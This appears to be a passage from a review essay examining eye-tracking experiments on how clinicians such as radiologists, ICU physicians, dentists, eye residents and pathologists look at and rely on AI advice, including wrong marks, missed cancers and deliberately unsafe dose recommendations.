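When the AI was wrong, participants with access to explanations rejected its advice in 56.5% of readings, compared with 51.2% for participants without access. Each group made 168 such readings, so the difference is about nine correct decisions. Han and colleagues do not treat this difference as evidence of better diagnosis. Even if every reading were independent, a difference this large would arise by chance about a third of the time.

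The researchers also recorded whether participants zoomed in, inspected part of the X-ray with the software or, where possible, opened the card. The following numbers for wrong advice are calculated from the reported percentages.

| | No explanation | Explanation available |
|---|---|---|
| Checked, then rejected the advice | 29 | 42 |
| Checked, then accepted it | 19 | 21 |
| No recorded check, rejected it | 57 | 53 |
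| No recorded check, accepted it | 63 | 52 |

After a recorded check, participants rejected wrong advice in 60% of readings without explanations and 67% with them. Without a recorded check, they rejected it in about half of the readings in each group. Checking was associated with better decisions, but participants who already doubted the advice may have been more likely to check. The two groups' figures are also not fully comparable, because only one group could open a card. Participants who studied the X-ray closely without zooming or clicking were counted as not having checked.

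In about a third of the recorded checks of wrong advice, the participant still accepted it. These participants may have looked in the right place but been unable to tell whether there was fluid, in which case looking more might not have helped. *Stimulus over expertise* (2026) describes a similar gap between where people look and how well they perform in research on learning. In one experiment, a visible instructor drew viewers' eyes away from the teaching material, but the viewers did no worse on a learning test.

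The chest X-ray experiment gives the better evidence that clinicians check more when the AI gives an explanation tied to visible features than when it gives only an answer. The dermatologists also looked more when they had explanations, but their extra fixations could have fallen on the text or the outline. When Chanda and colleagues examined only the cases in which the AI was wrong, they found no significant difference between the two phases. The larger effect on wrong advice has therefore appeared in only one of the two experiments, which had mostly junior participants and asked a single yes-or-no question. Both explanations named features in words, so the results may not apply to heatmaps. Other researchers have tested how heatmaps affect reliance, but without recording gaze.

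The evidence that explanations improved decisions is weaker. The dermatologists became more accurate, but practice could explain the gain, and the on-site results suggest more agreement with the AI in general. In the chest X-ray experiment, participants looked more when they had explanations and rejected wrong advice slightly more often, though that increase is uncertain. To have an 80% chance of detecting an increase of that size, researchers would need roughly 1,400 readings with wrong advice in each group, about eight times as many as Han and colleagues had. They would need still more because one person's readings tend to resemble each other. Both studies included few AI errors. Other experiments focus on such errors by giving doctors unsafe treatment advice along with an explanation.

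## Eye-tracking experiments with wrong AI advice

An AI that reads mammograms can fail to mark a cancer, or it can mark healthy tissue. Taib and colleagues designed an experiment to compare how these two errors affect the person reading the mammogram. They presented the results to British breast radiologists in November 2025 and published the full paper in the journal *Radiology* in July 2026.

Ten readers from the NHS Breast Screening Programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI while an eye tracker recorded their gaze. Six weeks later they read the same mammograms with a commercial AI from Lunit, which outlined every region it scored at least 10 out of 100 for suspicion. The AI missed 14 of the 40 cancers and marked 14 of the 20 healthy women. These were real AI errors, unlike the simulated ones in the Japanese chest X-ray experiment, but the researchers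 deliberately included far more of them than readers would meet at work.

| AI error | Measure | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed a cancer (14 women) | Median sensitivity | 71% | 39% |
| Marked a healthy woman (14 women) | Median specificity | 21% | 39% |

With AI, readers did worse on the cancers it missed but better on the healthy women it wrongly marked. The typical reader found ten of the 14 cancers the AI missed when reading alone, but only five or six with AI. Of the 14 healthy women with false marks, the typical reader correctly cleared three alone and five or six with AI. Both changes were statistically significant (P = .002 and P = .004).

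### Why a missing mark and a false mark had different effects

A false mark is easier for the reader to check than a missing one. She can look at the outlined tissue, decide that it is normal and move on. To find something the AI failed to mark, she has to search both breasts as thoroughly as she would have done alone. The missing mark also gives her a new reason to dismiss any spot she was unsure about, such as a faint density.

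The false marks may also have reassured readers, because many could have carried low scores. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* (2026) shows a healthy woman's mammogram on which the AI placed three marks, two with a score of 35 and one with a score of 10. Six of the ten readers wrongly recalled her when they read without AI, but only two did with it. The researchers counted the case as a false alarm because the AI had displayed marks, but a reader could reasonably take a score of 10 out of 100 to mean the spot was probably harmless. If readers cleared her for that reason, they were following the AI, just as they were when they passed over a cancer it hadn't marked.

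The false marks also could add few unnecessary recalls, because the typical reader had already recalled 11 of these 14 healthy women without AI. Their mammograms must have looked suspicious to people too. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) found a different effect in brain scans. Readers working without AI rated about 60% of the falsely marked cases as unremarkable. With the false marks, inexperienced readers gave that rating in only seven of 30 readings, down from 19. Very experienced readers gave it in 19 of 30 both times. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, advises radiologists that false marks pose comparatively little risk to their judgement. The brain-scan results suggest that this is not true for beginners, though it may be for experienced readers.

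Readers may also have become more reluctant to recall anyone in the second round, which would lower sensitivity and raise specificity even if they were not responding to the AI's errors in particular. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, another experiment with an unusually high proportion of cancers, sensitivity also fell (by 7%) and specificity also rose (by 28%) with AI support. A general reluctance should also have reduced recalls among the 26 cancers that the AI marked correctly, but Taib and colleagues do not report sensitivity for those in their abstract. A second group of readers who read the mammograms twice without AI would show how much of the change came from repetition.

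The fall of 32 percentage points applies only to cancers that the AI misses. If an AI missed ten of every 100 cancers and readers responded as they did here, they would overlook about three more cancers in every 100, but they might find more than three extra among the 90 that the AI marked. The Dutch radiologists, whose AI was seldom wrong, became more accurate overall. But readers who rarely see an AI fail may also trust it more than Taib and colleagues' readers did, and so overlook a larger share of the cancers it misses. Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, used a less extreme mix of right and wrong advice, with wrong advice on 12 of 90 chest X-rays.

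AuntMinnie reports that Taib and colleagues want developers to reduce misses without increasing the number of marks. They put misses first because readers may dismiss false marks. Readers took a median of 25 seconds over mammograms with no marks and 34 seconds over those with four or more, although mammograms with that many marks may have been harder to read anyway. Lowering the AI's threshold for marking would catch some of the missed cancers, but it would also add marks to healthy tissue, and the threshold in this experiment was already only 10 out of 100. To reduce misses without adding marks, developers would have to make the AI better at telling cancers from healthy tissue.

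A reader also gets no signal when the AI misses a cancer, so she can't easily learn from experience that its performance has slipped. In an editorial that Hall quotes, Paola Clauser warns that even experienced radiologists may overlook a change that follows a software update to the AI or the mammography machine. She recommends that each institution regularly test its AI on a separate set of cases representative of its own patients.

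### What the eye tracker recorded

Taib and colleagues report two changes in gaze when readers had AI. Readers made fewer fixations per second on mammograms with a cancer that the AI had missed (0.44 instead of 0.47, P = .03). According to the meeting abstract, they also made shorter fixations on healthy women's mammograms with false marks (0.54 seconds instead of 0.56). AuntMinnie reports the shorter fixations for the missed cancers instead. This is probably a mistake, because Hall quotes the *Radiology* paper, in which the researchers interpret the shorter fixations as "a quicker, more superficial review of FP prompts", meaning false marks.

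The difference was 0.02 seconds, close to the interval between two samples from a tracker that records 60 a second, so "superficial" is a strong word for it. Readers also made better decisions about the women concerned, whereas neglecting the evidence would probably have led to more errors. They may have recognised harmless tissue a little faster, either because the score was low or because they had seen the mammogram before.

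The rate of 0.44 fixations per second is too low to include every pause of the eye during a reading. It amounts to one fixation every 2.3 seconds, whereas someone looking steadily at an image usually makes two or more each second. The durations in this experiment suggest that each fixation lasted more than half a second, but even then, fixations would fill only about a quarter of the reading time.

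The abstract does not define the measure further. The researchers may have counted only fixations in one region, such as the breast or the area around the cancer, or their software may have counted only long, steady pauses. The tracker may also have lost track of readers' eyes some of the time. The region matters because fewer fixations around a cancer would mean that readers inspected it less, while fewer fixations on the whole mammogram could mean a less thorough search of any part of it. The figure is also a rate, so a reader who made the same number of fixations but took longer would score lower.

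According to Hall's quotation from the paper, gaze changed only when the AI was wrong. This is some evidence that practice wasn't the cause, since practice should affect gaze on all the mammograms. But only six of the mammograms showed healthy women whom the AI had correctly left unmarked, too few to detect a small change. The change in fixation rate could also be due to chance. If the researchers tested two independent gaze measures in each of the four groups of mammograms, they would get at least one P value of .03 or lower about a fifth of the time even if the AI had no effect on gaze.

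### Whether the gaze changes explain the missed cancers

In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* (AuntMinnieEurope, 2026), the radiologist Filippo Pesapane writes that the eye-tracking data explained why sensitivity fell. Taib and colleagues similarly say that readers missed the cancer because they searched less when the AI failed to highlight the right area. But the fixation rate fell by only about 6%, while sensitivity fell by almost half.

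A small average drop in fixation rate could still include a large drop at the cancers. At 25 to 34 seconds per mammogram, 0.03 fewer fixations per second means one fewer fixation per reading, or slightly less. Over ten readers and 14 cancers, that is roughly 105 to 143 lost fixations. The medians suggest that the readers missed about 45 more of these cancers with AI than without it. If all the lost fixations would have landed on those 45 cancers, there would be two or three for each extra miss, which might be enough to turn a detection into a miss. So reduced search could explain the result, but only if almost all the lost fixations were looks at the cancers.

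It seems more likely that readers looked at many of these cancers about as much as before but judged them differently. A missing mark could make a reader more likely to dismiss something she had noticed, even if her eye movements stayed the same. The radiologist in Japan who agreed with nearly every box also looked longer at the boxed lesions, so readers can rely heavily on the AI while looking at lesions as much as usual or more.

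Researchers could test these explanations by sorting the missed cancers from each round into Kundel and Nodine's search, recognition and decision errors. An average over the whole mammogram can't distinguish these errors. The remedy depends on the type of error, since telling readers to search the whole breast would do little to help a reader who had already seen the cancer and decided it wasn't one.

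### Unsafe drug doses in a simulated intensive care unit

Wrong treatment advice is easier to notice than a missing mark, because a doctor can compare the recommended dose with the one she had in mind. Researchers at Imperial College London used this kind of advice in a simulated intensive care unit and described the experiment in two papers. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) analyses the gaze of 19 physicians. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) analyses the decisions of all 38 participants. Only 19 participants had usable eye-tracking data, so both papers' gaze results come from the same people and can't confirm each other.

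Each physician assessed six simulated patients with sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The room contained a mannequin, a monitor showing vital signs, a paper chart and an experimenter playing a nurse. The physician first prescribed the next hour's doses of intravenous fluid and noradrenaline, a drug that raises blood pressure. A large screen beside the bed then showed the AI's recommended doses with four explanations, and the physician could revise the prescription. Finally, the physician said whether they would stop the AI's recommendation if a machine were about to carry it out.

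The researchers wrote all the recommendations themselves. They gave each physician safe advice for four patients and unsafe advice for two, such as a dramatic increase in noradrenaline for a patient whose heart valves were infected and leaking. The advice for the first patient was always safe, to establish some trust. They also told the physicians that the AI had done well on past data but that nobody had yet evaluated it prospectively.

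Physicians stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. Festor and colleagues put the figure for unsafe advice at 92% when they also count physicians who asked for a senior colleague's opinion without stopping the recommendation. A senior colleague would probably have rejected the advice, but the experiment did not test this. In one of the two unsafe cases, the nurse then made three scripted attempts to change the physician's mind. Two of the 38 physicians, both junior, switched from stopping the unsafe recommendation to accepting it.

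Even when most physicians rejected unsafe advice, it could still affect their own prescriptions. The researchers measured its pull as

influence = (final dose − initial dose) / (recommended dose − initial dose).

Festor and colleagues measured influence as how far physicians moved from their first dose towards the AI's recommendation, where 0 means ignoring the advice and 1 means adopting it. If a physician first chose a noradrenaline dose of 0.10, the AI recommended 0.50 and the physician settled on 0.18, the influence would be 0.08/0.40, or 0.2. The study found no significant difference in influence between safe and unsafe advice. Because the unsafe noradrenaline doses were so extreme, though, a similar degree of influence could produce a larger change. Physicians moved their noradrenaline dose by an average of 0.08 micrograms per kilogram per minute after unsafe advice, compared with 0.01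 after safe advice. For fluids, the shift was smaller after unsafe advice, at 40 millilitres an hour instead of 80. The physicians whom unsafe advice influenced most tended to ask for a second opinion, which would have offered some protection.

### Where the physicians looked

Physicians made an average of 962 fixations on the AI screen when the advice was unsafe and 704 when it was safe (P = .002). They may have looked more because the recommended dose surprised them, as each had a prescription of their own to compare it with. The dermatologists also made more fixations when they disagreed with the AI.

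Fixations on the explanations rose less, from an average of 75 to 94, and the increase was not statistically significant. Nagendran and colleagues attribute the increase across the whole screen almost entirely to the recommendation itself. But the averages appear to be for each explanation, and if so, the four explanations together received about 76 of the 258 extra fixations, or 30%. The researchers acknowledge that they had too few participants to detect a difference for the explanations. Their result is therefore weak evidence that physicians ignored explanations when the advice was unsafe, and it is compatible with a moderate increase in attention to them.

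After they saw the recommendation, physicians also didn't look significantly more at the chart, monitor or mannequin when the advice was unsafe than when it was safe. Festor and colleagues interpret this as no outward attempt to work out why the AI might be wrong. But the physicians had just examined the patient and committed to a dose, which limits what their later gaze can show. A physician who already knows that the patient has leaking heart valves doesn't need to read it again to reject a dangerous dose of noradrenaline.

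Nagendran and colleagues also found no strong evidence that the number of fixations correlated with how far physicians followed the AI's advice, whether it was safe or unsafe. With 19 people, they could have detected only a fairly strong correlation. The sample also wasn't fully representative, since senior physicians made up about half of all participants but only a third of those with usable gaze data.

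### Four explanations that did not change with the advice

The AI was fictitious, but Nagendran and colleagues modelled its explanations on those for reinforcement learning systems, which learn from records of past treatment which actions tended to lead to good outcomes. All four appeared at once, each in its own corner of the screen:

- **The margin over other doses.** A reinforcement learning system gives each possible action a Q-value, its estimate of the long-run benefit of taking that action for a patient in this condition. A sentence described the difference between the Q-value of the recommended dose and those of the alternatives. A small difference would mean that another dose was almost as good in the AI's estimate.
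- **Predicted mortality.** The display showed how the AI expected the patient's short-term risk of death to change if the doses changed.
- **Important measurements.** A mainly graphical display ranked the five pieces of patient data that had contributed most to the recommendation.
- **Past examples.** A longer text described the three training examples that had influenced the AI most.

For a given patient, these explanations were identical whether the recommended dose was safe or unsafe. The researchers kept them the same so that the quality of the explanation would not vary with the safety of the advice. As a result, physicians could not identify unsafe advice from the explanation alone. At best, they might have noticed that it fit the recommended dose poorly. If the explanations contained little that could expose the error, studying them more closely would not have helped physicians much.

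Every group in the experiment also received explanations, so it can't show whether explanations made physicians more or less likely to reject unsafe advice. Nagendran and colleagues suggest a design with six conditions, in which safe and unsafe advice would each come with a good explanation, a poor one or none. If explanations work as intended, good ones should help physicians reject unsafe advice more often than poor ones do. They also cite an experiment with non-clinicians in which advice had more influence when it came with an explanation, but the quality of the explanation seemed to make no difference. Those participants may have treated the presence of an explanation as a reason to trust the advice.

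### Rated usefulness and gaze

After the simulation, the physicians rated the usefulness of the explanations from 0 to 4. They gave explanations in general an average of 3.2 but the past examples 1.4. For each of the four types, the physicians' ratings did not correlate with the number of times they had fixated on that type.

The past examples also received the most gaze of any explanation relative to their size. Nagendran and colleagues compared the share of gaze each area received with the share expected by chance, given how much of the physician's view it filled.

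| Explanation | Gaze compared with chance |
|---|---|
| Past examples | 6.1 times |
| Predicted mortality | 5.3 times |
| Margin over other doses | 4.2 times |
| Important measurements | 3.3 times |

Nagendran and colleagues conclude that researchers who rely on ratings alone will miss important parts of how physicians use explanations. A physician can call an explanation useful after barely looking at it. But an explanation can also attract many looks because it is long or confusing. The past examples contained the most text, while a physician could take in a ranking of five measurements at a glance. A physician might also have read the examples carefully and then correctly judged them useless. Neither a high rating nor a long look shows that an explanation improved a decision, so researchers need to compare decisions made with and without it.

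The researchers also used blink rate as a sign of attention, but it is no easier to interpret. People usually blink less when they concentrate. The physicians blinked about 12 times a minute while looking at the ordinary clinical sources and 24 times while looking at the AI's output. They may have concentrated harder on the patient's data, but the difference could also come from reading, because the lowest rate was for the paper chart and people tend to blink less when they read dense material.

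### How far drug doses resemble images

In the intensive care experiment, the explanations and the evidence were in different parts of the room, so it was clearer which one a physician was looking at than when an explanation is overlaid on an image. But three of the explanations gave physicians little to check by looking, since a doctor can't find something like a Q-value in a patient's chart. Only the list of important measurements directed them to evidence in the room. A failure to consult explanations about drug doses is therefore weak evidence about whether a radiologist would inspect a region that an explanation marked for checking.

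Wrong advice is also harder to define for sepsis treatment than for breast cancer diagnosis. A biopsy can establish whether a woman has breast cancer, but there is no agreed correct dose for an individual patient with sepsis, and the physicians' own first prescriptions varied widely. The researchers therefore used extreme doses that most specialists would consider unsafe as the wrong advice. Physicians might have rejected fewer recommendations if the errors had been subtler, as many errors on medical images are.

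Unsafe doses are most like false marks, because in both cases the AI proposes something that the clinician can examine and reject. The simulation did not include the equivalent of a missed cancer, which would be an AI failing to warn that a patient was deteriorating. Nothing on the screen would look wrong in that case, so the physicians' success at stopping extreme doses doesn't show that they would notice the problem. The experienced mammogram readers coped with false marks but still missed more of the unmarked cancers.

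The results for explanations also can't be applied to heatmaps, because heatmaps can change with the AI's answer and can reveal an error by highlighting the wrong place. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes an experiment with deliberately altered AI advice in which junior radiologists made fewer biased decisions when they had heatmaps.

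## What clinicians do when they can switch the overlay on and off

In two eye-tracking experiments, clinicians decided for themselves when to see the AI's overlay, which gave them the chance to examine the image first.

### Dentists looking for tooth decay

*Expert gaze as a usability indicator of medical AI decision support systems* (Castner, Arsiwala-Scheppach and colleagues, 2024) recorded the gaze of 22 Berlin dentists as they looked for decay on bitewings, X-rays that show the crowns of the back teeth. All had more than two years of clinical experience. Each dentist read 20 X-rays and drew slips of paper to decide which ten would come with AI. The software, dentalXrai Pro, coloured decay red and fillings blue, and listed its findings in a panel to the right of the X-ray. Dentists could switch the AI on and off as often as they liked.

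Every dentist used the overlay. On average, they first switched it on after 47 seconds, 44% of the way through their time on the X-ray. They had it on for an average of 24% of their viewing time, with individual dentists ranging from 13% to 50%.

The dentists switched the overlay on an average of 8.4 times per X-ray, for about 21 seconds. The 21 seconds must be the total per X-ray, since a typical reading lasted only 109 seconds, so the overlay stayed on for roughly 2.5 seconds at a time. The dentists may have been flipping between the coloured and plain versions of a tooth, or checking one tooth at a time. Either would fit checking better than one long look would. The dentists varied widely, though, with some switching the overlay on about once per X-ray and others nearly 20 times.

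| Median per X-ray | Without AI | AI available |
|---|---|---|
| Reading time | 87 seconds | 109 seconds |
| Time fixating the X-ray | 49.1 seconds | 54.4 seconds |
| Time fixating the surrounding interface | 2.3 seconds | 5.5 seconds |
| Fixations on the surrounding interface | 10.6 | 20.9 |

Only the two interface measures differed significantly. Dentists in this experiment looked at the X-ray for at least as long when the AI was available, so the panels seem to have added viewing time without reducing the time spent on the X-ray. However, Castner and colleagues warn that panels like these could draw attention away from the image and interrupt an expert's search.

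In the 179 readings with AI, dentists' gaze moved from the AI's list of findings to the X-ray 912 times and back 896 times, or about five round trips per reading. When the AI was unavailable the panel was blank, yet the tracker counted 258 moves between it and the X-ray in 170 readings. Some of those were probably errors, because the researchers had widened each area of interest by 3 degrees. Errors on that scale can't explain the ten moves per reading with AI, so dentists were going back and forth between the list and the image. The counts don't show whether they looked at the tooth they had just seen listed.

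The tracker took 60 samples a second, which the researchers considered too slow for studying saccades. They also discarded 80 of 440 recordings because the tracker had captured less than 60% of the gaze signal.

Two of the researchers, Falk Schwendicke and Joachim Krois, co-founded the company that makes dentalXrai Pro. Castner and colleagues state that the company had no role in the study's design, analysis or publication. Castner and another researcher were affiliated with Carl Zeiss Vision. The European Union funded the work.

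### How much of the first look was the dentists' choice

Castner and colleagues conclude that dentists used the AI as a second reviewer, to confirm what they had already found. But Arsiwala-Scheppach, Castner and colleagues (2023) report in a companion paper on the same trial, *Impact of artificial intelligence on dentists' gaze during caries detection*, that the procedure had every dentist assess the plain X-ray first, whichever slip they had drawn. The dentists could choose only how long to spend on it.

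The dentists usually spent long enough for a real examination before they first turned the AI on. They took 47 seconds on average, more than half the time that a whole reading typically took without AI. But the share of the reading that passed before the first switch varied widely (mean 44%, standard deviation 32 percentage points), so some dentists must have turned the AI on almost at once.

The companion paper also reports which teeth the dentists looked at. With AI available, they made more fixations on teeth with fillings (a median of 68, compared with 47 without it) but no more on teeth with decay (17 in both groups), although they were looking for decay. Arsiwala-Scheppach and colleagues suggest that the fillings' overlays attracted more attention because they were larger and their blue stood out more against the grey X-ray. If so, the overlays led dentists to look more at fillings,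 which were irrelevant to the task.

Dentists with AI also made fewer fixations on teeth with neither decay nor fillings (25 versus 32) and moved less often from one tooth to its neighbour. Both changes could mean that they searched the unmarked teeth less thoroughly. However, the two groups were randomly assigned different X-rays, and those read with AI may have shown fewer healthy teeth.

Arsiwala-Scheppach and colleagues describe viewing with AI as more efficient, partly because dentists noticed decay and fillings sooner. But none of the differences in time to first fixation was statistically significant, and the overlay could hardly have caused them. The median time to the first look at a decayed tooth was under seven seconds in both groups, and dentists switched the AI on about 40 seconds after that, on average.

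In the same trial, dentists found more decay when they had AI, and specificity did not fall. Neither gaze paper relates use of the switch to whether the AI was right. The software's reported sensitivity was 83% and its specificity was 75%, so it probably made enough mistakes to test whether dentists who looked for longer before switching it on were better at overruling it when it was wrong.

### Eye residents with a heatmap trained on specialists' gaze

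In *Co-Annotator*, Li, Freeman and colleagues (2026) studied eye residents reading optical coherence tomography (OCT) scans, which show the retina's layers in cross-section. The residents had to decide whether each eye was normal or had wet macular degeneration, in which abnormal blood vessels grow and leak fluid.

The heatmap came from a model that the researchers had trained partly on the eye movements of eight retina specialists. During training, the software minimised

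total error = diagnostic error + α × mismatch between the model's attention and the specialists' gaze.

A larger α makes the model attend more to the places where specialists looked. With α at 0.05, the model classified 88.4% of validation scans correctly, compared with 86.1% when it learned nothing from gaze. Two of the other four values tested gave worse results than using no gaze data. The heatmap is therefore better described as a prediction of where a specialist would look than as proof of a better diagnosis.

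Ten residents read scans of three sets of 15 eyes, with five scans per eye. Only for the second set could they switch a heatmap on and off, using a right-click. An eye tracker recorded their gaze 250 times a second.

| | Before the heatmap | With the heatmap | After the heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses | 92.7% | 88.7% | 90.4% |
| Time to final diagnosis | 10.0 seconds | 10.8 seconds | 7.4 seconds |
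| Total time per eye | 20.0 seconds | 18.9 seconds | 14.4 seconds |
| Divergence of gaze from the heatmap | 3.00 | 3.17 | 3.28 |

Li and colleagues conclude that the heatmap did not compromise accuracy, but their experiment was too small to show this. The fall of four percentage points was not statistically significant, and with about 150 readings in each set, the data are compatible with anything from a fall of about ten points to a rise of two or three.

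The last row gives the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is higher when two maps are less alike. Residents' gaze matched the heatmap less while they had it (P = .039) and even less after the researchers took it away (P = .008), which is surprising because the heatmap was meant to show them where to look.

### Checking, avoidance or practice

Li and colleagues report that residents read the scan first and turned to the heatmap only after forming an impression. One resident described answering first and using the heatmap "in hindsight". In a follow-up study, another resident complained that scans appeared with the overlay already on. This resident's first instinct was to switch the overlay off, reach a view from the raw scan, and then switch the overlay back on as a check. Unlike the dentists, this resident had to remove the overlay to get an unaided look, so the account is good evidence of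 a preference for looking first.

The software logged every interaction, but Li and colleagues do not report when residents switched the heatmap on or how long they kept it on, so this is still only an account. The time to final diagnosis offers some indirect support, since a check at the end of a reading would add time. It rose slightly with the heatmap, when practice should have shortened it, and in the follow-up study it rose from 10.8 to 13.3 seconds with AI guidance. Neither increase was statistically significant.

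The gaze data fit this explanation less well. If residents searched the scan as usual and then checked the highlighted spots, their gaze should have matched the heatmap slightly more closely. They might have spent their remaining time on areas the heatmap hadn't highlighted, but the experiment didn't test that.

Avoidance is no better an explanation for the divergence. Residents switched the heatmap off when its colour was too spread out, and one wanted to "kill the noise". But someone who turns an overlay off should look at the scan much as before. To raise the divergence, she would have to avoid looking at the highlighted tissue itself, and she would have no reason to keep doing so in the third set, which had no heatmap but showed the highest divergence.

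Practice is a strong alternative explanation for the gain in speed. Residents took 28% less time per eye after seeing the heatmap than before (P < .001), and Li and colleagues suggest that they had learned where to look. But everyone read the sets in the same order, and in the paper's statistical model residents were already speeding up before they had seen any heatmap. The following times for a healthy eye are calculated from that model.

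| Set | First eye | Last eye |
|---|---|---|
| Before the heatmap | 21.6 seconds | 8.8 seconds |
| With the heatmap | 16.0 seconds | 11.4 seconds |
| After the heatmap | 10.9 seconds | 6.4 seconds |

By the end of the first set, residents were reading about as fast as their average in the third. They may have become quicker with practice, with a temporary slowdown while they learned a new display. The model fits straight lines to very variable reading times, so these figures are rough. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate learning from familiarity with the task.

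Practice might partly explain the gaze results too. A resident who reads faster makes fewer fixations, which leaves a patchier gaze map, and a patchy map differs more from a smooth heatmap even if she looks for the same things. Reading time fell from each set to the next while the divergence between gaze maps and heatmaps rose. Speed doesn't seem to be the whole explanation, though, because residents also got faster in the follow-up study and divergence did not rise.

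Residents still most plausibly used the heatmap to check a view they had already formed, because they described doing so and the delay in reaching a diagnosis is consistent with it. The rise in divergence isn't evidence for this. A control group that read all three sets without a heatmap would show how much of the change in gaze and speed came from practice.

### Adding a draft of the findings

In the follow-up study, eight residents, three of whom had taken part in the earlier experiments, received the heatmap and a draft list of findings that a language model had written from the scans. The divergence, again measured before, with and after guidance, went from 3.58 to 3.50 to 3.30, which was not a significant change.

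Li and colleagues suggest two reasons why gaze no longer moved away from the heatmap. Residents may have found what they needed in the text and had less reason to look elsewhere, or they may have read the text and paid less attention to the heatmap. The researchers favour the first explanation because residents reported moderate reliance on the guidance (3.75 out of 7) and described checking the text and the heatmap against each other. That rating covered the guidance as a whole, so we can't tell from it which part residents used.

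The heatmap may also have had no effect for the text to remove. The fall from 3.58 to 3.30 is exactly as large as the rise in the first experiment, but chance could easily produce a change of that size among eight people. The two groups also differed by 0.58 before either had received guidance in its experiment, about twice the rise that the text supposedly prevented. To find out whether text alters the effect of a heatmap, researchers would have to compare the heatmap with and without text in the same experiment.

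The combination made residents more productive. They went from 3.40 correct diagnoses a minute before guidance to 4.76 with it (P = .023), and their accuracy rose from 83.3% to 93.3% (P = .094). The time saved came from editing comments, which took 4.8 seconds less per eye. Total time per eye fell by only 3.9 seconds, so the rest of the reading became no faster.

The residents also kept 85.5% of the 497 findings in the drafts, above Li and colleagues' target of at least 70%. Li and colleagues regard the deletions, and the 19 findings that residents added, as signs of active editing. But they don't report how many of the retained findings were correct. In a separate test on 58 samples, no more than about 62% of the findings the language model listed matched the reference labels, judging from the reported precision and recall. The scans in the follow-up study may have been easier, and the labels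 may have left out real findings that a specialist didn't mention, but residents could still have kept many wrong findings.

### Fewer hotspots and a reason for each

Residents found the heatmap too busy. They asked for "2 or 3 main points of interest" and for a way to filter it, for example to show only fluid. They also wanted a reason for each hotspot. One resident, who had already noticed that the highlighted spot looked abnormal, objected that "just telling me where to look isn't enough". In an earlier test of the text alone, three of four residents gave their highest rating to a feature that would link each phrase to the part of the scan it described.

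Li and colleagues turned these requests into design principles and drew a mock-up in which selecting a finding highlights only the matching region. They haven't tested the mock-up, and only one researcher sorted the survey answers into themes. Beginning residents preferred more guidance at the start than senior residents did.

Doctors have made similar requests for years. In *Producing radiologist-quality reports for interpretable artificial intelligence* (2018), five doctors scored explanations of hip fractures. They gave heatmaps an average of 4.4 alone and 8.8 with a sentence of text. In *Lessons Learned from Designing an AI-Enabled Diagnosis Tool for Pathologists* (2020), pathologists liked boxes that gave them a concrete place to start but did not find an attention map useful. The paper recommends letting pathologists click on a suggested region to compare it with tissue the system had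 not picked.

A reason for each hotspot would give clinicians something specific to check and dispute. The case for fewer hotspots is less certain, because more of the scan would be unmarked and clinicians might assume those areas are normal, as the British mammogram readers may have done with cancers that the AI missed. Clinicians' requests may also differ from what would help them most.

The position of the switch may matter too. Castner and colleagues suggest moving it closer to the X-ray, which would reduce how far clinicians have to move their eyes but make it easier to turn the AI on early. A hospital that wanted clinicians to look at every image unaided first would need software that hides the overlay until they have recorded an initial opinion.

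## Slide navigation, gaze and reliance among pathologists

The dentists could see a whole X-ray at once, but a pathologist sees a whole digital slide only as a small overview. To judge individual cells, she has to zoom in and move across the tissue one part at a time. She can therefore miss a tumour because she never looked at that part of the slide or because she never enlarged it.

### Tissue that never reaches the screen

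A slide image 100,000 pixels wide and 100,000 high has ten billion pixels. In *PathoGaze1.0*, Thai, Li and colleagues (2025) recorded pathologists working on a standard clinical monitor, which shows fewer than four million pixels at a time. Viewing the whole slide at full resolution would take more than 2,700 screenfuls, or 45 minutes at one second each. The pathologists took about a minute per slide on average. They could skip blank glass and dismiss some tissue at low magnification, but they still had to choose which parts to enlarge.

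A pathologist who chooses badly where to zoom in may make a navigation error, which Thai and colleagues define as failing to bring a tumour into view or never displaying it at a high enough magnification to see it. The magnification requirement matters because the overview puts every tumour on the screen from the start.

Navigation errors come before the search, recognition and decision errors that Kundel and Nodine described. An AI mark on the slide overview could prevent a navigation error by showing the pathologist where to zoom in, or cause one if she zooms in only on the marked areas.

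### Mapping gaze onto a slide

An eye tracker records a position on the screen, but the tissue at that position changes whenever the pathologist pans or zooms. Researchers therefore also need a log of what the slide viewer displayed. In *Zoom behavior during visual search modulates pupil diameter*, the viewer logged its position and magnification about ten times a second, while the eye tracker took 250 samples a second. Thai and colleagues matched the two records by time and estimated the view between log entries where necessary. They then converted each fixation to a place on the slide. For the horizontal position, the calculation is

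slide position = screen position × (width of slide area shown / width of screen) + left edge of slide area shown.

If a screen 2,560 pixels wide shows a 10,240-pixel-wide strip of the slide, starting at slide pixel 40,000, each screen pixel covers 4 slide pixels. A fixation in the middle of the screen, at pixel 1,280, then falls on slide pixel 1,280 × 4 + 40,000 = 45,120.

Converting screen pixels to slide pixels also multiplies the tracker's errors. An error of 50 screen pixels in this view is 200 slide pixels, or about 0.05 mm of tissue. In an overview of a slide 100,000 pixels wide, it is nearly 0.5 mm. Fixations at high magnification are therefore much better evidence of which tissue a pathologist examined. Thai and colleagues let pathologists sit without a chin rest, as they would at work, and the average error was 1.1 degrees in their first experiment and 1.9 in their second. They warn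 that fixation locations are less reliable in the five sessions where the error exceeded 2 degrees.

### What pathologists miss without AI

PathoGaze1.0 contains 1,140 readings by 11 pathologists working without AI. They checked 397 slides for breast cancer that had spread to lymph nodes. In the first experiment, ten pathologists read the same 60 slides. In the second, a year later, nine pathologists, eight of them from the first, each read a different sample of 60.

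| Tumour diameter | Correct, first experiment | Correct, second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| No tumour | 100% | 98.4% |
| More than 2 mm | 94.7% | 94.7% |
| 0.2 to 2 mm | 41.2% | 49.2% |
| 0.2 mm or less | 10.0% | 7.1% |

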